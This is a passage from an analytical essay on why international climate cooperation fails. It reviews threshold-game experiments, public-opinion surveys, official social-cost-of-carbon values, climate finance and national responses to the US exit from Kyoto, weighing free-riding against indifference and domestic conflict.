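Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the width of the range. If a group plans to contribute enough to reach the top of the range, a student who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95, because the student also gives up the €0.05 payment. Holding it back raises the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the range in chips. The student therefore gains on average by cheating once the range is wider than about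 15.8 chips.

| Threshold | Expected loss from dropping one chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

At 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster, but at 140 to 160, every group failed. The theory predicted this sharp change, which makes the experiment unusually good evidence that the incentives caused the failures. But the top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they are probably the same groups and not a replication.

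Indifference remains a possible explanation for these results, because free-riding requires some of it. When the total is between 100 and 200, a student with a concern weight above about 0.44 would buy even the expensive chips. The cheap chips are a stricter test because, even in a group that is sure to fail, each one costs €0.10 and gives €0.05 to each of ten people. That makes it worth buying for anyone with a concern weight above about 0.11. Yet 30 percent of the students facing the 100-to-200 range bought no chips. Unless they misunderstood the game, they gave very little weight to the other nine.

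Newer experiments let players watch one another over ten rounds, as governments do. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell gave groups of six Australians either a known threshold of 120 dollars or an unknown one between 0 and 240. Cooperation was again worse when the threshold was uncertain. Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between 84 and 156 dollars did not raise contributions. Narrowing it to between 108 and 132 did, but still did not reliably prevent the disaster.

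*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), by the same researchers, complicates the earlier results by showing that certainty about the danger is not enough when preventing it is expensive. In its online experiment, 750 people played in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and would lose 90 percent of whatever they had left if the group failed. All 25 groups reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, but only 64 percent reached a known threshold of 150. The higher threshold leaves each player 10 tokens after success instead of 20, so there is less to gain. If everyone had to contribute at once, a selfish player would do so only if they thought the chance of the others contributing was above one third, compared with one ninth for the lower threshold.

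When the target was low, an uncertain threshold also reduced cooperation less than in earlier repeated games. With a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens, 80 percent of groups contributed at least 100 tokens, although the theory predicted about 66 from selfish players. Contributing 100 tokens still left about an even chance of disaster. The researchers think the range was too narrow to have the effect seen in the earlier games.

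### Unequal wealth and promises

In the experiments described so far, all players started with the same amount of money. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, introduced inequality by having a computer play the first three rounds of the collective-risk game for 240 students. In equal groups, the computer contributed €2 a round from each player's money. In unequal groups, it contributed €4 a round from three players' money and nothing from the other three's. The "poor" players then took over with €28 and the "rich" with €40. Groups that missed the target faced a 50 percent risk of losing everything.

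If everyone in an unequal group then paid €2 a round, the rich would finish with €26 and the poor with €14. If everyone stopped paying, they would finish with €20 and €14 on average. Equal payments from then on therefore gave the poor no reason to cooperate. To give them one, the rich had to pay more than an equal share, and they could pay up to €20 each without being worse off on average than if the group gave up. The experiment tested whether they would pay more.

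Without communication, five of ten equal groups and two of ten unequal groups reached the target. When other groups could twice announce non-binding pledges of how much they would pay, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups succeeded. The samples are small, and if pledges had no effect, chance alone would produce an increase at least as large as the one among unequal groups, from two to six, about one time in twelve.

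In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich paid extra until rich and poor had each given about €20. In those that failed, the rich gave €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17, including the €12 that the computer had taken from them. The rich were already paying more in the successful groups in the first free round, €3.17 compared with €2.06 in the failing ones. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor but only 62 percent of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more. Rich players who held back were risking their own money as well as everyone else's, which fits a bargaining problem better than indifference. But selfish players could also hold back to bargain, so the result is weak evidence of how much the rich cared for the poor.

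In later experiments with unequal stakes, including *Resource heterogeneity* and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023), poorer players contributed a disproportionate share. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), messages between players helped cooperative people keep contributing when their group fell behind, but did not change the behavior of the real free-riders.

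### When other people get the benefit

In all these games, the people who pay are also the people the disaster would hurt. Testing concern for others requires a game where these are different people, such as the deadlock game, in which the party that must act has little at stake.

In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013), by Jennifer Jacquet, Milinski and colleagues, each player had €40 to contribute from and another €45 that the group would lose with 90 percent probability if it missed the €120 target. Some groups would receive the €45 in cash the next day and others after seven weeks. For the remaining groups, the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees, which would benefit the climate decades later. Seven in ten of the next-day groups reached the target, according to *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the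 climate game* (2020), by Hurlstone, Price and colleagues. None of the 11 tree groups did, although one reached €116, according to Jacquet in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*. The seven-week delay had a weaker effect than the tree planting.

This result could reflect indifference, mistrust of the other players, or doubt that the trees would help, and the design does not separate the three. A group that paid €120 would have raised expected spending on trees from €27 to €270, about €2 more for each euro paid, so players who refused may have valued a euro's worth of trees at less than half a euro of their own money. But they also needed five other people to pay, and had more reason to doubt them than players in the cash groups did. They may also have doubted that a few oaks would help anyone.

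Hurlstone and colleagues repeated the next-day and tree versions with 180 people in Australia and again found much less cooperation when the money went to trees. Other groups playing for trees read three short messages during the game. One was about death and what people leave behind, another about the powerlessness of future generations, and the third about the sacrifices of those who fought in the Second World War. Cooperation recovered in these groups, although the messages didn't change the payoffs. Either concern for later people is easy to strengthen, at least for an hour, or the messages convinced players that the others would now pay.

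Concern also depends on who the others are. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kimberly Wade-Benzoni in which university staff divided $7 between themselves and another participant. They gave less if the other person would take part six months later, and less to a student from another university than to a colleague at their own.

Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), used a different game, in which five players share a pool of 100 units and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for another group of five; otherwise, all later groups get nothing. Players gain nothing from leaving units behind, so a selfish player takes 20.

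Most players were not selfish by this measure, since 68 percent took 10 units or fewer. But only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group had refilled, and no full pool was left by the fourth group. If four players take 10 units and the fifth takes 20, the pool is gone. If each player has a 68 percent chance of taking 10 or fewer, all five do so only about 15 percent of the time. So a group's failure to protect later people is poor evidence that most of its members did not care about them.

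The experimenters then had each group vote and made everyone take the median amount. All 20 pools survived. Under this rule, a pool survives if at least three of the five players vote for restraint. If 68 percent of players had still favoured restraint, that would have happened about 81 percent of the time. The share rose to 88 percent, which raised the chance to nearly 99 percent. Most of the improvement came from overruling the selfish minority, and the rest from people who held back once nobody could exploit them. The vote may overstate players' concern for others, because voting for restraint costs a player money only when the other four are evenly split.

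Voting failed when it bound only three of the five players. In simulations based on the players' real choices, 1.5 percent of pools lasted 15 generations under partial voting, compared with 84 percent under full voting. Hauser and colleagues liken partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol. In a follow-up, Hauser and others concluded that voting can also sustain cooperation when players are unsure where the threshold lies.

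A newer version of this game separates mistrust from indifference most cleanly. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, recruited visitors to a public science festival in Montpellier. A pool of 60 units refilled for the next generation if the present one took no more than 30, for up to five generations. In one condition a single person decided for each generation, and in the other three people each took up to 20 units without communicating. In both, a player earned an extra €4.50 by taking the maximum instead of a fair share, so the temptation was the same.

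A person deciding alone has no contemporaries to mistrust, so leaving enough for the next generation requires only concern for those who come later. Of the people deciding alone, 97.8 percent left enough. Among those deciding in groups of three, 69.9 percent took a fair share or less. The pool would last an estimated 4.7 generations with one decision-maker and 1.7 with three. Successful restraint in the groups of three also benefited three times as many people, so holding back required less concern from a player who trusted the others.

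Almost everyone in this sample cared enough about later participants to give up €4.50, but the presence of other decision-makers stopped more than a quarter from doing so. Bayle and colleagues suggest that some players may have expected the others to take too much, making their own restraint useless, while others may have felt less responsible in a group and told themselves that the pool would survive anyway. The second motive is closer to weak concern than to mistrust. The researchers did not ask players what they expected of others, so they cannot say how common each motive was. They also think festival visitors were probably more environmentally minded than the general public.

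The results in Montpellier differ greatly from those for the oak trees in Jacquet's experiment. A fair share cost €20 in Jacquet's experiment and €4.50 in Montpellier, where the cash would go to other festival visitors. People may care about a stranger at the same festival but much less about someone abroad or not yet born.

### Students and states

The obvious objection is that students playing for €20 differ from states. A government might give up a percentage of national income for decades, and it answers to voters and industries. Players also know that the experimenters gave them their stake, and may be freer with it than with their own money. The evidence on this last point is mildly reassuring. In Mokos (2024), participants who earned their stake before a climate game cooperated more than those who received it for nothing.

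The usual reply is that these experiments test mechanisms and do not forecast what governments will do. When experimenters change only the range of a threshold and cooperation collapses, the change in range caused the collapse, whoever the players are. This is a good defence of comparing versions of a game, but it does not make the success rates informative about states. The 2026 online results show how much those rates depend on how expensive the target is.

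Most laboratory games about shared disasters exclude two possible causes of treaty failure, disagreement about the danger and conflict over who bears the costs. Experimenters tell all players the same odds, so the players have little room to disagree about the danger. Each player also decides alone and bears the whole cost of contributing, so there are no domestic losers to block a contribution. These games can show that mistrust or free-riding is enough to cause a disaster that everyone wants to avoid, but not that either one is why real negotiations fail.

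In *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators?*, Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt (2010) recruited people who had worked in international climate policy to play two simple online games about dividing money. These participants considerably disliked being better off than others, and their attitudes did not differ significantly between world regions. The 2007 version of the study, *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations?*, reported that they disliked unequal outcomes more than students did in a similar experiment. This counts against the idea that negotiators are personally callous, but the participants were dividing money as private individuals. Dannenberg and colleagues concluded that regional differences in climate policy owe more to national interests than to different ideas of fairness.

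Representing others may change how people play. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) divided 18 players into six "countries" of three, each with a representative. As the title indicates, the most successful strategies were extortionate: a player contributes less than a fair share but makes it worthwhile for the others to cover the gap. A representative who plays this way still wants the target met but is bargaining over who pays for it.

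## What citizens say and what official valuations imply about harm abroad

A government that wants to cut emissions may hold back because it expects voters to punish it for the cost. Voters might object because they don't want to pay while other countries pollute, or because they don't care much about the people who would benefit. Pollsters can partly separate these reasons by varying what their questions say about what other countries do and who gains.

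### Cutting emissions when others do not

In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) analysed two polls taken before the 2009 Copenhagen conference. In the first, people in the United States and 12 European countries chose between doing as much as possible about climate change "even if others do less" and doing only as much as others. On average, 79 percent chose doing as much as possible, with shares ranging from 61 percent in Turkey to 92 percent in Portugal.

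The second poll covered 16 countries, most of them developing. It asked respondents what their country should do if other countries reached a deal in Copenhagen, and then what it should do if they did not.

| The respondent's country should | Average of 16 countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Act in both cases | 86% | 73% |
| Act only if others agree to | 8% | 12% |
| Act only if others do not | 3% | 3% |
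| Act in neither case | 4% | 13% |

A person facing an assurance problem would give the second answer, and a committed free-rider would give the fourth. If we take the answers at face value, each description fits at most a small part of the public.

The weakness of both polls is that the questions did not specify what action would cost. Tingley and Tomz checked whether people had assumed that action would be free. In the second poll, 60 percent expected that energy would have to become more expensive, and in every country these people supported acting alone at least as much as the rest did. This partly addresses the weakness, but people who expect energy to become more expensive have not necessarily agreed to pay a specific amount.

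Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 Americans, recruited online, what their country should do if most others changed their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100 (burn much more) to 100 (burn much less). The average was 53 if other countries stayed as they were, 64 if they cut a little and above 70 if they cut a lot. The average did not fall if other countries burned more. The sample leaned Democratic, but Republicans showed the same pattern. Just over half the sample gave the same answer whatever other countries did. The answers of another 23 percent consistently moved in the same direction as other countries' fuel use, and those of 5 percent consistently moved in the opposite direction.

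So some Americans want the United States to cut more when other countries cut more, but not to cut less when others cut less. This helps a country that is thinking of going first, but it is a problem for treaties that rely on members threatening to stop cutting if someone cheats. When Tingley and Tomz described a country that had broken its word and was expanding its fossil fuel use, only 3 percent of respondents wanted the United States to burn more in return. 37 percent wanted to cut off trade with it, and this rose to 51 percent if the country had broken a treaty rather than an informal promise. These answers favour something like a climate club, although Tingley and Tomz did not tell respondents what losing the trade would cost them.

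Later experiments mostly agree that support for climate action at home falls little when other countries fall short. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer concluded in 2019 that countries' failure to keep their commitments was unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris Agreement. Their *Domestic Provision of Global Public Goods* (2022) found the same asymmetry as Tingley and Tomz, this time in China as well as the United States. News that other countries were cutting emissions raised support for further cuts at home, but news that emissions were rising did not necessarily lower it.

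Conditional offers to cut emissions have less effect on public support for cuts than unconditional pledges. More than 120 countries have made part of their Paris pledge conditional on money or on action by others, according to Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*. If the public faced an assurance problem, an offer to cut more if others do should appeal to it. Aklin and colleagues tested such offers on more than 10,000 people in large emitting countries and found no sign that they raised the cuts people wanted from their own government. Unconditional pledges raised them slightly, but only when the pledges went beyond what the respondent already favoured. People may not believe conditional offers, in which case the result reflects the offers' lack of credibility more than the public's preferences.

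### Why larger treaties are more popular

Another group of studies seems to contradict all this, because their participants prefer treaties with more members. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) surveyed 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Each person saw four pairs of imaginary treaties and picked one from each pair. A computer set each treaty's cost, membership, penalties and other features at random, so if people chose treaties with a given feature more or less often, that feature must be the reason.

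People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a treaty with 80 member countries than one with 20, and 15 points more likely to choose one with 160 than one with 20. Cost mattered more. A treaty costing 1 percent of GDP was 10 points less popular than one costing 0.5 percent, and one costing 2 percent was about 25 points less popular. Going from 20 members to 160 therefore offset an increase in cost from 0.5 to about 1.3 percent of GDP.

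Almost anyone would prefer a large treaty to a small one, so this preference doesn't show that people fear free-riders. In Barrett's ten-country example, each member gains 0.5 from a treaty of four and 6.5 from a treaty of ten. A selfish person prefers the larger treaty because it delivers more for the same contribution. Someone who cares about foreigners as much as about themselves also prefers it, since it does more for foreigners too. Neither of them needs to worry about being exploited. The preference also doesn't show that a person would cut more if others did, because in the example one's own cut is worth 1 regardless of what the others do. People may also take a long list of members as a sign that the treaty is sensible.

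Bechtel and Scheve compared types of respondent to find out why people preferred treaties with more members. Among those who strongly supported climate cooperation in general, having 160 members instead of 20 raised support for a treaty by 20 points, compared with 9 among those who supported cooperation weakly. This suggests that people wanted more members because they make a treaty work. Respondents also played a small game with gift cards. Those who gave more when their partner gave more were almost twice as sensitive to membership as the others, so fairness probably mattered to them too.

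The same experiment includes a rough version of the penalty test, which separates free-riding from deadlock. Respondents slightly preferred a low penalty to none, while a medium one lowered support for a treaty by 2 points and a high one by 5. Strong supporters of cooperation didn't object to medium penalties, but support among weak supporters fell by 7 points. But all the penalties were small. The highest was about 0.4 percent of GDP, while the cheapest treaty cost 0.5 percent. For a country that gets back little of the benefit from its own cuts, paying the fine would have been cheaper than complying. Respondents who rejected the high penalty may have disliked the idea of paying fines, or may have seen that this one wouldn't work.

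Some of the answers on sharing costs are hard to explain by self-interest. Respondents in rich countries favored dividing costs according to current emissions 5 to 7 points more than having only rich countries pay. But they favored dividing costs according to past emissions about as much as current emissions, even though rich countries would then pay nearly all of the costs. They seem to have responded more to the principle that polluters should pay than to what it would cost them.

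Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, reported that the right design features could turn majority rejection into majority support in the three European countries. In the United States, they raised support from 29 to 47 percent, still short of a majority.

Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, examined the reasons more directly. They asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax in their own country. Half read that only their country would introduce it, and half that other major economies would too. Some also read an expert view of how much damage the tax would avoid.

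| What respondents read about the tax's effect | Support if their country acts alone | Support if others join |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 59% |
| It will avoid most of the damage | 57% | 62% |
| It will avoid a little of the damage | Almost no difference between the two | |

If people wanted other countries to join only because that makes a policy more effective, telling them how effective it would be should have removed the difference in both of the lower rows. It did so only in the last row. Bechtel and colleagues take this as partial support for the effectiveness explanation, and they found that people also expected a joint tax to share the costs more fairly. The effect is modest, whatever the reason for it. Out of every 100 people, 53 supported the tax if their country acted alone and 41 did not support it even if others joined, so other countries' participation won over a net 6.

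In a second experiment, which included Americans, people chose between scenarios that set carbon costs both at home and in other major economies. Respondents disliked high costs abroad about a third as much as high costs at home, whereas selfish free-riders should want foreigners to pay as much as possible. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that people may have feared pressure to match the foreign effort or cared about foreigners' finances. Respondents also showed some reciprocity. Very high costs at home reduced support by 25 points when other countries paid very little and by 21 when they paid a great deal. Most of the aversion to costs at home therefore did not depend on how much others paid.

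### What people believe about one another

The best-known evidence for an assurance problem comes from a survey of 125 countries. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre and colleagues, 2024) reported that 69 percent of people said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming, and 89 percent wanted their government to do more. According to the University of Bonn's *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024), interviewers chose people at random within each country and reached 129,902 of them, by telephone in rich countries and in person in poor ones.

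Interviewers also asked what share of their fellow citizens would give the 1 percent. The average guess was 43 percent, and Our World in Data notes that people in every country guessed too low. Someone who would pay only if most others would, and who believes that just 43 percent would, will keep their money even though 69 percent are willing to pay. Publishing the true figure would in principle solve this assurance problem.

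There are two reasons for caution. The guesses were about compatriots, whereas a treaty depends on what people think of other countries. The guesses may also have been more accurate than they look, because people may judge others' willingness to pay more realistically than their own. Saying yes to an interviewer does not commit anyone to paying, and if many of the 69 percent would not pay in practice, 43 percent could be a fair estimate of those who would.

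The first gap has since narrowed. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre 2025) surveyed 12,000 people in eleven rich countries, including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and offered rewards for accurate guesses about support for a global climate scheme. The typical respondent underestimated support in their own country by 16 points, and those outside the United States underestimated support among Americans by 22 points. The second underestimate is the kind of mistrust between countries that the assurance explanation requires.

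It is less clear that correcting such beliefs would change much. When researchers in an earlier survey told some Americans how many of their compatriots backed the scheme, about half of that group supported it, as in the other groups. However, *They reduce, we reduce* (Fairbrother, Tam and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States, found that people who thought other countries were likely and willing to act supported more climate policy at home. This was a correlation, and people who favour climate policy may be more inclined to think well of other countries' efforts.

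### Paying for people abroad

Support for climate policy is weak evidence of concern for foreigners, because people may support it for their own children's sake. Support for sending money abroad is better evidence. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025), Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch asked about a plan to cap global emissions, auction permits to polluting firms and divide the revenue equally among all the world's adults. The average person in a rich country would lose money and the poorest people in the world would gain. After the researchers explained this, quizzed people on it and gave them the right answers, 54 percent of Americans and 76 percent of Europeans in four countries supported the plan.

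An obvious objection is that people can express such support without giving anything up, and Fabre and colleagues put more effort than most into answering it. They first checked whether people were lying to look generous. People in one group saw a list of policies and reported how many they supported, but not which ones. A second group did the same with the climate plan added to the list. The second group's average was higher by 0.62, which implies that about 62 percent supported the plan, compared with 65 percent who said so when asked directly. The difference is too small to be evidence of lying.

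They then offered a petition and said they would send the result to the head of state's office. Support held steady in the United States and fell by 7 points in Europe, to 69 percent. In another test, 60 percent of Europeans and 58 percent of non-Republican Americans preferred a political platform that included the plan to one with no foreign policy. Arguments reduced support more than the petition did: it was 11 points lower among Americans who first read six arguments against the plan and three in favour.

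None of these tests made anyone pay. The closest was a lottery in which respondents decided how much of a $100 prize they would give away if they won. They were as willing to give to poor Africans as to poor people in their own country, except Americans who had voted for Trump or not voted. This is evidence that many people value a foreign stranger about as much as a stranger at home. It is weak evidence of how much they value either stranger relative to themselves, because with thousands of entrants and one winner, promising the entire prize cost a few cents on average.

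Another possibility is that people sincerely support a plan because they don't expect it to happen. Fabre's 2025 survey tested this by telling half the respondents about recent steps towards international transfers. They became 7 points more likely to think large transfers were coming, and their support rose by 1 point. If their support had depended on thinking the transfers unlikely, it should have fallen. However, the change in belief was small, and respondents hadn't yet had to pay anything.

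Fabre found that people rarely think about global inequality. When asked open questions at the start, respondents talked about the cost of living and almost never mentioned global inequality as a neglected issue. When they divided the revenue of a global wealth tax among five uses, they gave public services in poor countries 17.5 percent on average, slightly less than an equal share. A party's promise to tax millionaires worldwide and send 30 percent of the money to poor countries made people 4 points more likely to prefer its programme. A government that ignores such a public will not lose many votes, even if the public is not indifferent.

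Other countries' participation again made little difference. Acceptance of a climate scheme fell from 68 to 65 percent when the participants' share of world emissions dropped from 72 to 33 percent. Fear of free-riders therefore doesn't explain why rich countries have no such scheme. Asked whose interests they had in mind when they voted, 45 percent of people said humanity or all sentient beings, and 32 percent said their fellow citizens.

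### The official price of a tonne of carbon

Voters seldom have to put a number on harm to foreigners, but government economists sometimes do. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To estimate it, economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with a little extra carbon dioxide, and add up the difference in damage over the following centuries. They give later damage less weight, using a yearly discount rate. An agency can then compare the result with the cost of avoiding that tonne.

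The figure depends heavily on whose damage counts. Most of the harm from an American tonne falls outside the United States, and a government can leave that part out. The choice reveals a concern weight:

*w* = (value used − domestic damage) ÷ (worldwide damage − domestic damage)

Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage worldwide, $7 of it at home. A government that values the damage at $7 gives harm to foreigners a weight of 0, and one that values it at $50 gives that harm a weight of 1, the same as harm at home. A value of $20 would imply a weight of about 0.3.

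Those are roughly the American figures at a discount rate of 3 percent. The Obama administration counted worldwide damage and put it at about $50 a tonne for emissions in 2020. In 2017 the first Trump administration told agencies to follow older guidance that focuses on effects within the United States, and the figure fell to about $7. The Biden administration returned to counting worldwide damage in 2021, at $51 a tonne, and in 2023 its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised the estimate to $190.

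| Administration | Value per tonne | Damage counted | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | About $50 | Worldwide | 1 |
| Trump, first term | About $7 | United States | 0 |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 | Worldwide | 1 |
| Biden, 2023 | $190 | Worldwide | 1 |
| Trump, second term | None in most decisions | None | About −0.16 |

The increase from $51 to $190 came from newer damage estimates and a discount rate of 2 percent, not from the Biden administration caring more about foreigners. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as $13.80 today at 2 percent, $5.20 at 3 percent and 12 cents at 7 percent. The first Trump administration also published a figure of about $1 a tonne, calculated at 7 percent. Comparing that $1 with the $50 would mix up indifference to foreigners with indifference to people not yet born.

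The last row is unusual because its weight is negative. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump withdrew the official estimates, and in May the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on emissions unless a law plainly required it. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. Using no value amounts to using zero, which produces the negative weight when combined with the figures above. That doesn't mean the administration wants foreigners harmed. Zero also leaves out $7 of damage to Americans, so indifference to foreigners can't be the full explanation. Trump argued in his order that the calculation had a poor scientific basis and shifted business to less efficient producers abroad. The first claim is a belief about the danger,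 and the second is close to Albanese's argument about replacement coal. An administration protecting its fossil fuel industry would have reason to make both claims.

Even the zero for Trump's first term is imprecise, because nobody knows well what share of the damage falls within the United States. Obama's economists put it at 7 to 23 percent and called even that range speculative. On a total of $50, the domestic damage would be $3.50 to $11.50, so a value of $7 could imply a weight on harm abroad anywhere between 0.08 and −0.12. The models also mostly leave out harm that would reach Americans indirectly, through trade, migration or war.

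The main objection to the weight of 1 is that a selfish government might also count worldwide damage, in the hope that others will do the same. The Biden administration gave this as one of its reasons. Each tonne avoided anywhere saves the United States $7, so a purely selfish government could justify paying $50 to avoid a tonne only if that cut led to six more tonnes of cuts abroad. The United States emits about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so if every other country matched its cuts percentage for percentage, each American tonne would lead to about seven tonnes of cuts abroad. Reciprocity could therefore justify the worldwide figure without any concern for foreigners, provided nearly everyone responded in full. With a concern weight of 0.2, about two tonnes abroad would be enough.

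The domestic figure is therefore the more informative of the two. A government that uses it gives foreigners no weight in that decision and expects little response from them. But an official figure is a narrow basis for judging a country, because it affects only the rules that agencies already have the power to make. The United States under Biden valued a tonne of carbon dioxide at $190 but had no national carbon tax, because Congress would not pass one.

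### Climate finance

The money rich countries send to poorer ones for climate purposes is harder to dismiss as evidence than a figure in a regulatory analysis. In 2009 developed countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, they raised $83 billion in 2020 and first passed the target in 2022, with $116 billion. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, developing countries wanted $1.3 trillion a year. Developed countries agreed to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, and the agreement called on everyone, including private investors, to work towards the larger figure. In 2025 the United States cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, a UN fund for developing countries, and in January 2026 Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the UN climate convention.

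Fabre counts about 1.42 billion people in high-income countries. Divided equally among them, the amount raised in 2022 comes to about $82 each, the 2035 goal to $211 and the request to $915. The $82 overstates the donors' generosity, because more than two thirds of the public money in 2022 was loans, which the recipients have to repay.

Low transfers don't prove indifference, because donors who care can also give too little. Suppose a dollar of aid is worth $2 to the people who receive it, and each of two donors has a concern weight of 0.4, meaning it values a dollar of benefit to them at 40 cents. A donor that gives a dollar values the result at only 80 cents, so neither gives. If both gave a dollar, each would value the combined result at $1.60, which is more than the dollar it gave. Both would therefore sign an agreement to give together, but without one they give nothing, just as indifferent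 donors would.

One way to tell coordination failure from indifference is to look at what climate finance is for. Cutting emissions in India also benefits Germany, so a selfish donor has some reason to pay for it and a stronger reason to let others pay. A sea wall in Bangladesh does nothing for Germany's climate. Selfish donors who free-ride would fund some emissions cuts and almost no adaptation. In 2022 about $32 billion of the $116 billion in climate finance went to adaptation, which is more than indifference would predict unless donors were buying goodwill. It is also far below the need, since the UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that developing countries will need at least $310 billion a year for adaptation by 2035.

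If free-riding were all that held donors back, they should want to bind one another to fixed national shares, but neither the $100 billion nor the $300 billion goal set any. This counts somewhat against the free-riding explanation, though donors who want shares may still fail to agree on them, and donors have long argued that newly rich countries should pay too.

Free-riding by other donors is a secondary concern for voters in donor countries. In the survey by Fabre and colleagues, 62 percent of Americans and Europeans wanted more foreign aid, 17 percent without conditions and 45 percent with them. Of this second group, 48 percent, or about a fifth of all respondents, wanted other rich countries to give more as well, while 73 percent wanted to be sure that the money reached people in need and 67 percent wanted recipients to respect climate targets and human rights. In the experiment by Aklin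 and colleagues, people were also less willing to send money to a country that promised little by itself and made the rest of its pledge conditional, perhaps because they doubted that the country was serious. Much of the reluctance therefore comes from doubt that recipients will put the money to good use, which a promise by other donors to pay their share would not change.

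## How states' climate policies respond to one another

Tightening climate policy imposes costs on someone, so a government's behaviour is better evidence than a survey answer. The theories differ on how a government will react when others do more or less. The United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 and has since left the Paris Agreement twice, which gives three chances to observe how other governments react.

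### The American exit from Kyoto

Aklin and Mildenberger used the US withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 to compare collective action theory with distributive conflict. In its strong form, collective action theory predicts that governments will not adopt costly climate policies until a treaty restrains free-riders, and that they will match one another's efforts, so one country's retreat leads others to retreat. A weaker form predicts only that governments do less than they would if they could rely on everyone else to act. If distributive conflict drives climate policy, policy should change when power shifts at home between those who gain from it and those who lose, whatever other countries do.

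The United States was the world's largest emitter when it withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. If governments act on climate only when others do, its withdrawal should have discouraged everyone else. Aklin and Mildenberger counted the climate policies that governments adopted before and after the withdrawal and found no slowdown.

Politicians' statements at the time seem to contradict this. In July 1997, a few months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that did not also require developing countries to limit their emissions in the same period. In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol because it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would harm the economy. Australia's prime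 minister, John Howard, refused to ratify it in 2002, saying that it left out the United States and developing countries and would lead to job losses in Australia. When Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, its environment minister, Peter Kent, argued that a protocol without the United States and China could not work.

Aklin and Mildenberger regard such statements largely as rhetoric. A politician who wants to protect a coal or oil industry may prefer not to say so, whereas almost everyone thinks it fair to ask others to do their share. There are good reasons to agree with them. Like the Senate, Bush and Howard complained about costs at home as well as about other countries, and a treaty that covered every country would still have imposed those costs. Robert Byrd, one of the resolution's two sponsors, represented West Virginia, a coal state. In the letter rejecting Kyoto, Bush also dropped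 a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants, because he thought the limit would raise electricity prices. He rejected Kyoto partly because of input from the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, according to an American official's briefing notes for a meeting with the group three months later.

One way to test a politician's objection that other countries are missing from a climate treaty is to see whether the politician still objects after they join. China and India both made pledges under the Paris Agreement, but Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, complaining that the terms favoured those two countries. Someone who sincerely wanted equal effort could also have objected, because both pledges let emissions keep rising for years.

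Canada and Australia provide a better test, since each changed its position on Kyoto while the United States stayed outside.

| Country | Year | Government | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2002 | Centre-left (Liberal) | Ratified |
| Canada | 2011 | Centre-right (Conservative) | Announced withdrawal |
| Australia | 2002 | Centre-right (Liberal and National) | Refused to ratify |
| Australia | 2007 | Centre-left (Labor) | Ratified |

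The United States stayed out throughout, so its absence cannot explain these changes. The party in government explains all of them. China's emissions had grown a good deal by 2011, which gave Canada another reason to leave, but this was also true by 2007, when Australia joined. Howard had said that Australia would meet its Kyoto target without ratifying, which would be odd if he feared being exploited.

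Still, some governments did watch the United States. Canada's negotiators at Kyoto had instructions to set a target one percentage point from the American one. Canada promised a 6 percent cut, and the United States promised 7 percent.

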